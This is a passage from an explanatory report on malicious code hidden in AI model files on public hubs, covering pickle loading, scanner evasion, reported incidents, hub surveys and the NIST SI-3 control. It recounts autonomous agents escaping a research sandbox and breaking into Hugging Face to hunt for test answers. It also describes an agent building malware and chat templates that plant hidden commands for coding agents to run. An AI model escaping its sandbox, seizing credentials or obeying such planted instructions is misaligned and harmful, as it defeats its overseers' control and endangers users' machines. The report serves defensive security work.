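# Malicious code in serialized model files and malicious code protection controls

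## How loading a model file can run code, and what a federal security control is

A trained AI model is mostly a large collection of numbers. Developers save these numbers in a model file, and many upload it to a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish or download models. Hugging Face is the largest hub. Anyone who downloads the file gets a working copy of the model without paying to train it again.

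Several popular model file formats let a file contain instructions as well as numbers, and the program that opens the file follows those instructions. Whoever made the file can therefore choose what runs on the computer of anyone who loads it, with all the rights of that person's account. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists files on Hugging Face whose payloads (the parts that do the attacker's work) stole credentials or gave an outsider remote control of the machine. United States federal agencies work under a catalog of numbered security requirements, called controls. One of these, SI-3, deals with malicious code, but it is not obvious whether it covers a file of model weights.

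### What a model file holds

A model has a structure (how many layers it has and how they connect), weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and settings that its developers chose. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) lists all three as things a developer may want to save. In a running program, they are Python objects that refer to one another in memory, but disks and network connections handle only sequences of bytes. Serialization turns the objects into bytes, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from those bytes. A model that moves from one computer to another goes through both.

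PyTorch is the framework most developers use to build models. According to its *Serialization semantics* (2026), its standard save function writes a ZIP archive. A folder inside the archive holds the raw numbers, with one entry for each block of storage. Two small entries record a version number and the machine's byte order. An entry named data.pkl holds everything else, namely what each array is for, its shape, and which block of numbers belongs to it. PyTorch writes that entry with pickle, Python's built-in serialization format. So nearly all of a file of many gigabytes is inert, and only the small pickle entry can run code.

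In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) sort model formats into two groups. Data-based formats hold only values in a fixed layout. They include safetensors, which stores named arrays of numbers and a short description of them, and GGUF, a format for running language models locally. Code-based formats, of which pickle is the best known, hold instructions for rebuilding objects. They give developers more freedom, since pickle can save almost any Python object, including kinds its designers never thought of. Casey and colleagues point out that safetensors cannot store a model's structure. The structure usually comes from the code of an installed library or from Python files that the publisher puts beside the weights, so switching to safetensors removes code from the weights file but not the need for code.

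The two groups are not sharply divided. Kellas and colleagues treat a format's security as a matter of degree that depends on how much its operations can express. They group TorchScript (PyTorch's format for exporting a whole model as a program) and HDF5 with pickle because these formats permit executable metadata or callbacks during loading. They place TensorFlow's SavedModel and the exchange format ONNX somewhere in between because an attacker could abuse some of their operations in particular settings, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack. Casey and colleagues count ONNX as vulnerable outright. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, an older guide for users of the hub, treats TensorFlow checkpoints as unaffected.

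A file's extension does not always show whether loading it requires pickle. A NumPy array file, for instance, may or may not need pickle to load, so Qin and colleagues had to test such files one by one.

### The pickle machine

Qin and colleagues describe three stages in loading a pickle-based model. The framework's loader finds the pickle stream, a small virtual machine interprets it, and the resulting objects make up the model. The stream may be inside a ZIP archive, a TAR archive or a compressed file, and each framework has its own way of looking for it. A tool that checks the file for danger has to find the same streams as the loader, or it can pass a file without reading the dangerous part.

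The fullest description of the machine is in the comments of pickletools, Python's module for analyzing pickles. Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, keeps a copy of the module in its code base. A pickle is a program for this machine, which is simple and has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It reads each instruction once, from first to last, until it reaches one named STOP. It keeps objects in a stack and a memo. Instructions add objects to the top of the stack and remove them from the top. The memo is a numbered list from which later instructions can fetch an object again, so that two parts of a model can share one array without a second copy. The object on top of the stack at STOP is the result of loading.

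The machine that runs the file's instructions has no loops or conditions, but an attacker can still exploit it because some of those instructions use the Python installation of the person loading the file. Qin and colleagues group these instructions as import, invocation and alteration.

An import instruction puts an existing function or class on the stack. GLOBAL reads two names from the file, a module and something inside that module, and fetches the object they refer to. STACK_GLOBAL does the same with names already on the stack. A third route uses a number in place of the names, which Python looks up in a registry. In every case the file holds only a reference. Python's *pickle* documentation explains that pickle saves a function by its full name, without its code, so a file cannot supply a function of its own. But it can refer to functions in a standard Python installation that run operating-system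 commands or execute text as a program, and a pickle can contain that text.

An invocation instruction calls the function or class that an import instruction has fetched. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function with them, and puts the return value on the stack. NEWOBJ and similar instructions create a new object of a given class.

Alteration instructions change an existing object. For example, APPEND adds an item to a list, and SETITEM sets an entry in a dictionary. BUILD alters an object by restoring its saved state, but it can also make a call, because if the class defines its own method for restoring state, BUILD runs that method.

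Altering an object that the pickle has just made is generally harmless. But an import can also put an object that belongs to the running program on the stack, and altering that object has effects outside the model. Qin and colleagues describe how a file can use this to reach a dangerous function without naming it in the import instruction. The file first alters the registry that numbered imports rely on, then imports the function by number. The danger comes from the order of the instructions, none of which looks alarming on its own.

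Python's developers stopped trying to make unpickling safe in 2003. Early versions checked that a function was approved before REDUCE could call it. Python 2.3 dropped the checks, which the comments in the Chromium copy describe as the "abandonment of any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties. The documentation now opens with a warning to unpickle only trusted data. The comments also record a promise that the meaning of a pickle instruction will never change, so that old files stay readable. This makes the problem hard to fix, because removing or restricting REDUCE would break an enormous number of harmless files.

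### A file that prints a word

The smallest useful demonstration is a six-instruction file that calls Python's print function, which only shows text on the screen. The right-hand column gives the stack after each instruction, with the top at the right.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the names "builtins" and "print" | Imports the print function | print |
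| MARK | Puts down a marker, to show where the arguments begin | print, marker |
| UNICODE, with the text "hello" | Puts the text on the stack | print, marker, "hello" |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one bundle and removes the marker | print, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Takes the bundle and the function, calls print with "hello", and puts the return value on the stack | None |
| STOP | Takes the top object off and returns it to the program | empty |

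The word appears on the screen at the fifth instruction, before the file has finished loading and before the program loading it has received anything. If the program checks whether the result looks like a proper model only after loading it, the check comes too late to stop the code from running.

In this example the user would notice something odd, since print returns Python's empty value, None, and no model arrives. An attacker can avoid that, as a harmless example in Hugging Face's guide shows. The file contains an ordinary saved sentence, preceded by a few instructions that print a message. Whoever opens the file sees the message and then gets the sentence intact. Casey and colleagues compare a benign model file with a malicious one, in which the payload also comes first and would delete the files on the developer's machine. The pickle machine processes that file the same way as the print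 example. It imports a function, bundles the arguments and calls the function.

The pickletools module can list every instruction in a file without running any of them, and Hugging Face uses it to check uploaded files. A developer can also write a restricted loader, which limits what a file can request as it loads. Python sends every request for a named function or class through one method, find_class, and the developer can replace that method with one that refuses any name outside an approved list.

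### Why honest models use the same instructions

Harmless model files also routinely import and call functions, often for mundane reasons. A loader that refused both operations would therefore reject harmless files along with malicious ones.

The comments in the Chromium copy include the instructions for a small piece of test data: two numbers, a pair of numbers, and a dictionary whose one key is a string of three raw bytes, "abc". The two oldest versions of pickle have no instruction for raw bytes, so the saved file holds the three characters as text, with instructions to import an encoding function from Python's library and call it to turn the text back into bytes. The sequence is the same as in the print example (GLOBAL, some arguments, REDUCE), but here it only restores the original data.

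Library authors use the same mechanism deliberately. A Python class can define a special method, \_\_reduce\_\_, that returns a function and its arguments. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file, and when the file is loaded, the pickle machine calls the function to rebuild the object. Kellas and colleagues sketch a legitimate machine learning library as an example. Its array class returns a function that reads weights from a file, along with that file's name. When a user loads a model from the library, the pickle machine imports and runs the function. An attacker can use the same mechanism to run a harmful function.

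Loading even the simplest model requires running some functions. PyTorch recommends that developers save only a "state dict", a dictionary that pairs the name of each array with its numbers. According to PyTorch, its restricted loader still has to execute certain functions and build certain classes to restore a state dict, and it allows only a short list of them. More complex models need functions beyond these. For example, Qin and colleagues report that some YOLO models, which find objects in images, rebuild a component with getattr, a general-purpose Python function that fetches any part of any object by name. Attackers and honest developers both have uses for getattr, so finding its name in a file doesn't show which of them wrote it.

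Kellas and colleagues investigated one such case. A model that identifies names in English text, downloaded more than a million times, carried a notice on Hugging Face that some of its imports looked suspicious. The researchers examined the file's operations by hand, read the source code of the library that had produced it, and concluded that the model was benign. Few people who download a model will do that much work. A defense that checks only function names will miss attacks that use other functions if it relies on a short list of forbidden names, and will reject benign models if it relies on a short list of permitted ones. Whether a file is malicious depends on how it uses functions and in what order, which is much harder to check.

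### Four places for an attack

A downloaded model is usually a folder of files, and the serialized stream is only one of the places where an attacker can put malicious code. The stream has drawn most of the attention, with good reason, since Kellas and colleagues report that almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle.

A model repository can also contain code that runs when the model is loaded. Some models have a structure that no installed library supports, so the publisher adds Python files next to the weights, and some loaders run those files if the user permits it. An attacker can write a malicious program directly in these files instead of manipulating the instructions in a serialized file, and the format of the weights doesn't protect against this. Checkmarx, a software security company, advises users to rely only on models in a format such as safetensors and to always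 review the supplemental code.

Metadata and templates are easy to overlook because they look like description. Many language models come with a chat template, a short text that sets out how to arrange a conversation before the model reads it. The template can contain small pieces of logic, which the program running the model interprets. If the interpreter is powerful and the program doesn't confine it, using an untrusted template amounts to running untrusted code. A GGUF file can carry such a template in its metadata, so the file can be dangerous even though its format is data-based and nothing is wrong with the model's weights.

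An attacker can also use malformed bytes to exploit a mistake in the loader, even when the file contains nothing that any loader should execute. Many formats store a piece of text as a length followed by that many bytes. The pickletools code includes a test in which the stated length is 50,331,648 bytes but only six remain, and the reader stops with an error. A loader in a language such as C that skipped this check might read or write far outside its own memory, and a skilled attacker can sometimes use that kind of error to run code. PyTorch's developers try to prevent memory corruption in their restricted loader, but they concede that it might still be possible. They add that a file can load without trouble and still produce an unexpected object that causes corruption later, in the user's own code. Data-based formats reduce this danger by being simple, but they can't remove it, since a program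 has to parse them too.

All four differ from a backdoor that a model learns in training. Such a backdoor is stored in the values of the model's weights and changes the model's outputs, but it runs no code on the machine that loads the model.

### What a federal security control is

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines security controls as the safeguards or countermeasures within a system or organization that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and its information. NIST publishes a catalog of these controls, Special Publication 800-53, from which organizations choose what a system needs. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) and Circular A-130 of the White House budget office require federal agencies to use the catalog for their information systems, including those that contractors run on their behalf. NIST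 encourages private companies and state governments to use it too, but does not require them to.

The catalog sorts its controls into twenty families, each with a two-letter code. SI stands for system and information integrity, and the third control in that family, SI-3, is titled Malicious Code Protection. A control enhancement adds to a base control and has a second number in parentheses. For instance, CM-7 requires an organization to limit what its systems can do, and the enhancement CM-7(5) adds allow-listing, under which only named software may run. The base control doesn't include the enhancement, so a claim that a system "meets CM-7" doesn't imply that it uses allow-listing.

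NIST (2025) announced the current version of the catalog, Release 5.2.0, on August 27, 2025, in response to an executive order on cybersecurity. The release focuses on software updates and patches, and its few additions include a new control, SA-24.

No system needs every control in the catalog. A companion document, NIST Special Publication 800-53B, provides baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls. There are three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Impact means how much harm would follow if the system's information leaked, changed or became unavailable. A separate privacy baseline applies at every impact level. The 2025 release did not change any of these baselines. An organization starts with a baseline and tailors it by adding or dropping controls to fit its system. If many organizations run the same kind of system, someone can do the tailoring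 once and publish the result as an overlay. An overlay for AI systems could explain how a general control applies to a model file without changing the control.

The authorizing official decides whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, permits the system to operate. Whether a control stops a malicious file depends on how the system implements it, what the assessors found, and which gaps the authorizing official accepted. Two agencies with identical baselines can therefore treat the same download quite differently.

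Defense systems use the same catalog of controls but select from it differently. FISMA's requirements do not cover national security systems, which have their own instruction, CNSSI 1253, from the Committee on National Security Systems. DoD (2025), a guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems, explains that the Department of Defense must categorize all its systems under CNSSI 1253. A memorandum of October 2023 also requires the department's organizations to take their controls from that instruction, whether or not a system counts as a national security system. A defense office that uses a downloaded model to sort routine paperwork is therefore under CNSSI 1253, while a civilian agency doing the same work would start from a NIST baseline.

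The guide is less strict than the rules it cites, because it offers recommendations and lets the people in charge of a system choose which ones are appropriate and feasible. But every defense system, including AI systems, must go through assessment and authorization. If an organization departs from its baseline, it records the departure in the system's security plan so that the authorizing official can weigh it. Risks that remain open go into a plan of action and milestones, a running list of problems the organization still has to fix.

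DoD also describes inheritance, in which a model may rely on the protections of the infrastructure it runs on. This saves work and is reasonable for something like a locked server room. Inheriting protection against malicious code requires more care, because that protection may be an ordinary virus scanner. Hugging Face scans every file its users upload with ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, but according to its own guide, ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits.

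## Reported cases of malicious models on public hubs

Security companies that scan Hugging Face have found most of the publicly known malicious models. Several of these companies also sell scanners, so they benefit from alarming discoveries. Their reports usually name the repositories and give hashes (short fingerprints) of the files, so others can check the technical claims. Claims about victims are much harder to check, and most reports give little evidence for them.

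### Reverse shells in pickle files

In early 2024 JFrog, a software security company, was scanning every new model on Hugging Face several times a day. Its system flagged goober2, a PyTorch model from a new user named baller423. According to JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, loading the model file started a reverse shell contained in its pickle. A reverse shell is a program that connects from the victim's machine to the attacker's and gives the attacker a command line. The payload had separate code for Windows and for other systems.

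It is unclear whether the uploader meant any harm. The payload connected to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network. Soon afterwards JFrog found the same payload, with a different address, in a model with a warning on its page not to download it. JFrog saw both facts as signs that the uploaders might be researchers. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, interprets the Korean address the same way. JFrog adds that researchers shouldn't publish a working exploit that connects to a real address. That seems right, since anyone who loaded goober2 would have given a stranger access to their computer, even if the stranger was a researcher.

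To find out what the attacker wanted, JFrog set up a honeypot, an isolated machine with fake secrets on it, and let it connect to the attacker's server. The connection broke off after a day, and no commands had arrived. Hugging Face blocked another model from the second uploader after several complaints. JFrog took the complaints to mean that the users were victims, but a person can read a payload and report it without running it. Goober2 also disappeared from the hub. JFrog gives no download count for goober2 and does not say how the hub's scanner had labeled it. At the time, Hugging Face marked suspicious pickle files as "unsafe" but still let people download them.

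JFrog counted around 100 models on the hub with real, harmful payloads. The count excludes false positives and, by JFrog's definition, should also exclude harmless demonstrations, which account for most of the payloads that look malicious. Bug hunters, for instance, upload files that open the calculator to prove that they can run code, and JFrog's own researchers uploaded a file that Hugging Face's scanner missed. A scanner can therefore flag far more files than are actually harmful. JFrog classed files by what the payload does, so goober2 counts as harmful even if a student wrote it as an exercise. The report ends with an advertisement for a JFrog product that blocks malicious downloads.

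In February 2025 ReversingLabs, which also sells scanning software, reported two more models with reverse shells. One was called ballr7, and Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* points out that the name closely resembles those JFrog had found. The uploader had compressed both files in the 7z format instead of the ZIP format PyTorch uses. PyTorch's normal loading function can't open 7z files, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes a screenshot of the hub's scan results, in which ClamAV and a scanner from Protect AI found no problem. Picklescan, the hub's tool for pickle files, apparently did not recognize the file as a pickle.

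Both pickles were also broken. The payload came first, and the instructions became invalid soon after it. To test the effect of this, ReversingLabs made a pickle that writes a harmless text file, then damaged a copy near the end. Picklescan warned about the intact version, but on the damaged one it stopped with an error and missed the dangerous function. Loading the damaged version also ended in an error, but only after the text file had been written to disk. Picklescan checked that the whole file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, whereas the pickle machine runs each instruction as it comes.

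ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on January 20. The hub removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. Help Net Security estimates from screenshots that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of a new technique, since they didn't imitate any popular model, and it reported no victims. CyberScoop covered the story under the title *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, which is rather dramatic for two files that PyTorch couldn't open by default. Rapid7, another security company, found pickle-based model files on Hugging Face that look less like experiments. They installed remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control the computer.

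A file from March 2026 also seems to have been meant for users to load. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository whose settings file described a 24-layer model from Qwen2, a family of language models by the Chinese company Alibaba. Such a model needs about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was about 10 kilobytes and contained only a reverse shell. Its pickle was in an old archive format that PyTorch could still read but the scanners could not. Every scanner on the hub showed either "No issue" or "Queued", even though the command was in plain text.

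The model had 108 downloads in three days, and Hugging Face removed it after the finders reported it. The uploader had made twelve changes to the repository over two days, some only minutes apart. This pattern and the name of the uploader's organization, LQCTestingSpace, suggest someone debugging and trying things out, and some of the 108 downloads may have been the uploader's own. The finders call this the first confirmed real-world use of a scanner bypass that academics had already published. They add that a simple comparison of the file size with the claimed number of layers would have exposed the fake.

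### Code beside the weights

The larger cases of 2026 did not depend on a pickle. On May 7, HiddenLayer, a security startup that sells a model scanner, found malware in a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, that command led to a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the command came from outside the hub, the attacker could change the payload without editing the repository.

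No loader was involved, so people had to run the script themselves. Judging by the page's statistics, many apparently trusted it. The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thinks someone almost certainly inflated both numbers to make the repository look legitimate. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. Nobody knows how many of the downloads were real. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from two weeks earlier, under another account, with a nearly identical script. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter.

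In July 2026 Hugging Face itself suffered an intrusion that, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), began with a malicious dataset. The hub processes datasets automatically, and this one ran code on a processing machine by two routes, a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset and a template in the dataset's configuration. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published eleven days later, also describes two routes of entry. The incident is only indirect evidence about weights because no model file was involved, but repository code and templates carry the same risks when they come with a model.

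The intruder, a group of autonomous AI agents, took credentials and moved from that one machine into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know at first which model was behind the agents. Fortune (2026) later reported that they were OpenAI's models, which were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a test called ExploitGym. According to Elastic, a security software company, the agents had escaped from OpenAI's research sandbox and used another company's sandbox as a base. Hugging Face, which published its own account of the incident, confirmed unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets. It closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

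In October 2026, Pluto Security reported a cryptomining campaign on Hugging Face, in which seven accounts had uploaded 31 malicious repositories in two waves, starting in September. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, summarizes the findings for a Russian security news site. The attacker disguised the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The malicious code was in Python files beside the weights. If the user had turned on trust_remote_code, the setting that lets a loader run repository code, the malicious code ran before any weights were loaded, without exploiting a software flaw.

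The most popular repository, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and deleted rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. A later version could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run programs, and take over the host server.

Hugging Face's automatic checks did not detect the threat. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the attack used a newly written Python script. Pluto found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Pluto published its report, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy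 from another account was still available.

The campaign had more than 32,000 downloads, including 28,412 of qwen2-tiny by October 28. Pluto warns that this is not the number of infected servers, but it has better evidence of infections than most finders because it could trace payments to the attacker. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl, so the miner had probably run on some victims' machines. The attacker would probably have earned far more if most of the downloads had put a working miner on a server with graphics cards. Pluto also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. Pluto thinks the attacker is a Chinese-speaking criminal, based on comments in the code, the location of the servers and the hours of activity, but it has not identified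 anyone.

A month later, an AI agent uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's account, which was published on November 24, 2026. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the models came from ARTEX, a hacking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but could not identify the person directing the agent.

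The first model, supposedly a tuned version of Llama 3.2, had three triggers. The repository code and two pickle files contained the payload, and the chat template was written to escape the template interpreter. The payload collected keys and passwords from the machine's environment settings, along with a description of the machine, and saved them as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that monitors for suspicious connections might well miss this, since a server that downloads models routinely contacts Hugging Face.

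The payload ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload. It published the agent's API key and database password, and JFrog learned from the leaked data what had built the model.

Existing defenses cover much of this attack. PyTorch 2.6 and later use the restricted loader by default, which blocks the two pickles. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, restricts what the template can do, although some servers that run models do not. The repository code runs only with the user's permission. Five hours after the first upload, the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second model. It had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

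Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that same day. JFrog found no data stolen from a real victim, and it could check because the payload sent everything to repositories on the hub. In most cases, a lack of known victims means very little because the finder can't inspect the place where the payload sends its data.

### Models that ask someone to run a command

Three days later, on November 27, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious GGUF models that worked quite differently. Loading them does not run malicious code; a user or a coding agent has to run a command first. Düzgün, who publishes the work under the name Malspark, also offers a free scanner for such files, gguf-radar.

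Two of the models came from an account named Mir2k. A GGUF file begins with a header and tables that record where each array of numbers is. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the header, tables and arrays, so they ignore anything after the last array. Mir2k put a Windows trojan there. The model works normally, and the trojan remains on the disk as unused bytes.

Mir2k's chat template provides the missing step by adding an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the command language of Windows. The instruction never appears in the chat window. If the user copies and runs the PowerShell line, it extracts the trojan from the model file and starts it. The template only adds text, which is a template's normal function, so it doesn't have to break out of its interpreter, as the one in JFrog's case tried to do.

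Once running, the trojan can steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes, and watch the screen and webcam. It also targets two cryptocurrency wallets and mines Monero, a cryptocurrency, when the computer is idle. A scheduled task restarts it every ten minutes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, notes that the trojan cannot read passwords protected by Chrome's newer encryption.

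The other three models, from an account named timdedid, were identical copies aimed at coding agents. When the user's message contains a common phrase such as "What is", the template inserts a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands, which many people grant. Düzgün could not recover the script, and its purpose remains unknown.

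Avoiding pickle or using a restricted loader does not help against either version, because the loader is working as intended. Safetensors would have stopped the hidden trojan, since its loader rejects files with extra bytes at the end. But safetensors models also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, so an attacker could still use one to give an agent malicious instructions. Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and Düzgün later found them in real attacks. In Mir2k's case, the same file also contained a trojan.

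Mir2k also delayed the attack by uploading the two files with clean templates on November 22 and 24, then replacing both templates on November 26. A check of the templates at upload would have found nothing malicious. People who downloaded the models before the change have the trojan on their disks, but not the instruction that would lead them to start it.

According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. Mir2k had compressed one copy of the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for. Cornelißen points out that Hugging Face's virus scan, according to its documentation, covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and many language models are larger than that.

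The five models had 2,428 downloads on November 27, including 1,946 for Mir2k's two. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an independent check the next day found 2,807 downloads, and that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by then. A copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, on November 29. Cornelißen found that its hash matched the one Düzgün had published.

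Düzgün's title describes the downloads as "2400+ Victims", but the report explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. An infection would also require a Windows computer and someone willing to paste an unexplained command into it, or an agent with enough permissions. Cornelißen concludes that the number of infected machines is unknown.

### Downloads, infections and how common such files are

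The download count is a reasonable but only rough maximum for the number of people affected, which is how Düzgün and Faisal both use it. A company may download a model once and copy it to many machines through an internal registry, so Cornelißen advises companies to search those registries as well. Düzgün's figure also excludes the 173 downloads of the copy on Ollama. When a hub disables a repository, it does not remove the copies people already have.

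There are stronger reasons to think that most download counts overstate the number of victims. One person may download a file several times, automated systems download files that nobody ever loads, and attackers can inflate the count themselves, as HiddenLayer's case suggests. Some attacks also require the user to do more than download the file. The fake Qwen2 models needed permission to run repository code, and ReversingLabs' two files had to be unpacked from an archive that PyTorch could not open.

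The reports are even less useful for estimating how common malicious models are. Düzgün's scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, but it searched only for poisoned templates and hidden bytes in GGUF files, so five is not a count of every kind of malicious model. The scan also covered a single day, November 26. Hugging Face had already disabled JFrog's 13 repositories two days before, and the fake Privacy Filter had been gone since May.

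Some of the finders were also lucky that the attackers were careless. Pluto's attacker left backup files in a test account, JFrog's agent published its own password, and anyone who opened the March 2026 file could read its reverse shell. More careful attackers would be harder to find and may be missing from these reports. On the other hand, the reports may make malicious files seem more common than they are, because security companies have good reason to publish the ones they find but not to write about the millions of harmless files.

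## Surveys of public hubs: how common risky and malicious files are

Researchers have surveyed model hubs several times since 2023, and their results differ widely, mostly because they count different things. Their estimates range from 9% to more than 55% for the share of models that use pickle, and from five to tens of thousands for the number of dangerous models on Hugging Face. Files in formats that can run code are very common. Scanners flag fewer files, and most of the flagged files that researchers have examined were harmless. Confirmed malicious files are rare.

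### How many models use pickle

The newest figures come from Qin and colleagues, who collected 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 1, 2025 and June 30, 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They searched these for 13 file extensions that often indicate pickle and found 10,125 files. Hugging Face already had pickle scan results for most of the files, which the researchers accepted as proof that those files used pickle. They checked the other 1,266 themselves, for instance by loading PyTorch files in an isolated container, and found that 580 did not need pickle and one was inaccessible. That left 9,544 pickle files in 929 repositories (9.3% of the repositories sampled). The most popular of these files, from OpenAI, gets 7.2 million downloads a month.

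Older surveys report much higher shares. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) analyzed 705,991 model repositories, almost everything on Hugging Face in July 2024. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) examined 22,834 files from the 4,023 most-downloaded repositories. Kellas and colleagues took ten snapshots of popular repositories between January 2023 and March 2025.

| Survey | Date of the data | What the percentage is a share of | Result |
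|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | July 2024 | Formats found, counting each format once per repository | Over 55% pickle |
| Casey and colleagues | 2024 | Files in the most-downloaded repositories | 59% in formats they consider unsafe |
| Kellas and colleagues | March 2025 | Repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads | 44.9% contain pickle, 21% contain only pickle |
| Qin and colleagues | July 2025 to June 2026 | New repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads | 9.3% contain pickle |

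The 55% is a share of the combined format counts, not of repositories. A repository with both a PyTorch file and a safetensors file is counted once under each format. Zhao and colleagues counted about 363,000 cases of pickle. If no repository had two kinds of pickle, that would be 51% of all repositories, or 63% of those that contained a model, since 133,058 were empty.

The 59% covers more than pickle. Casey and colleagues also included NumPy, ONNX and HDF5 files, and researchers disagree about how safe those formats are. A percentage of files also gives more weight to publishers who upload many files. The 929 pickle repositories in the newest survey have about ten pickle files each, and a project that publishes every intermediate version of its model could add dozens more to a count of files while adding only one to a count of repositories.

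The last two rows are the most useful to compare because both surveys counted repositories and set nearly the same download minimum. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions without checking the files, but this probably explains little of the gap, since the extensions were wrong for only about 6% of the files in the later survey. The main difference is that Kellas and colleagues included popular repositories from any year, while Qin and colleagues included only those created in the previous twelve months. So new popular models seldom use pickle, but many of the older models that people still download do. Neither survey measured the share for all popular repositories in late 2026, which is probably between the two figures.

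Old pickle files persist even when a publisher adopts a safer format. Casey and colleagues later studied safetensors, following 1,032 repositories that were older than the format and still active in 2024. Of those that had converted their weights to safetensors, 98.7% also kept the old PyTorch files. Hugging Face has a tool that converts a model and sends the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. By August 2024 the tool had done this for about 35,000 repositories, and 83.5% of the requests were still open. Anyone can start a conversion of any public model, so many owners may never have asked for one. Other owners wanted to test the new file first, and a few reported that it crashed or performed worse than the original.

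Kellas and colleagues found that popular repositories containing pickle had over 2.1 billion downloads a month in March 2025, and that the number was rising. Repositories that also offered safetensors accounted for 1.7 billion of these. The figures are for whole repositories, so it is unclear which file people loaded, and many users of those repositories may never have opened the pickle. Repositories with only pickle had over 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most-downloaded models. They are better evidence of exposure because their users had no safer file to choose.

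### How many models come with their own code

Counts of pickle files leave out repository code, which can accompany weights in any format. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) searched five hubs for this code, using a tag that Hugging Face gives such models and the file names that loaders look for. They found it in 36,697 of the 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face (1.74%), and in 3.20% of those on OpenCSG and 4.65% of those on ModelScope, two Chinese hubs. All 42 repositories on the other two hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, had it.

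The 1.74% figure covers all of Hugging Face, including repositories that hardly anyone uses, so it isn't comparable with the pickle shares for popular models. It also understates how often some users will encounter repository code. Of the models with such code, 64% generate text, and new model designs are the most likely to need such code. The number of new repositories with code rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba released new families of language models.

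More than half of OpenCSG's repositories with code appeared in August 2024, which Siddiq and colleagues attribute to a new feature for mirroring repositories from other sites. Adding up the totals from several hubs would therefore count some models twice.

Siddiq and colleagues found that about half of the 128,487 Python files they had collected could run while a model loads. YARA, a tool that compares files with patterns from known malware, flagged 2,562 of the Hugging Face repositories. However, 83% of the matches were for a pattern that identifies a 3D graphics format, and most of the rest were for names of virtual machine software. Most of the warnings from Bandit, which looks for insecure programming, were about assert statements, which programmers commonly use to check their assumptions. The researchers concluded that the YARA matches were not clear evidence of malware, so their study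 measures how many models come with code but does not count malicious ones.

### What a flag means

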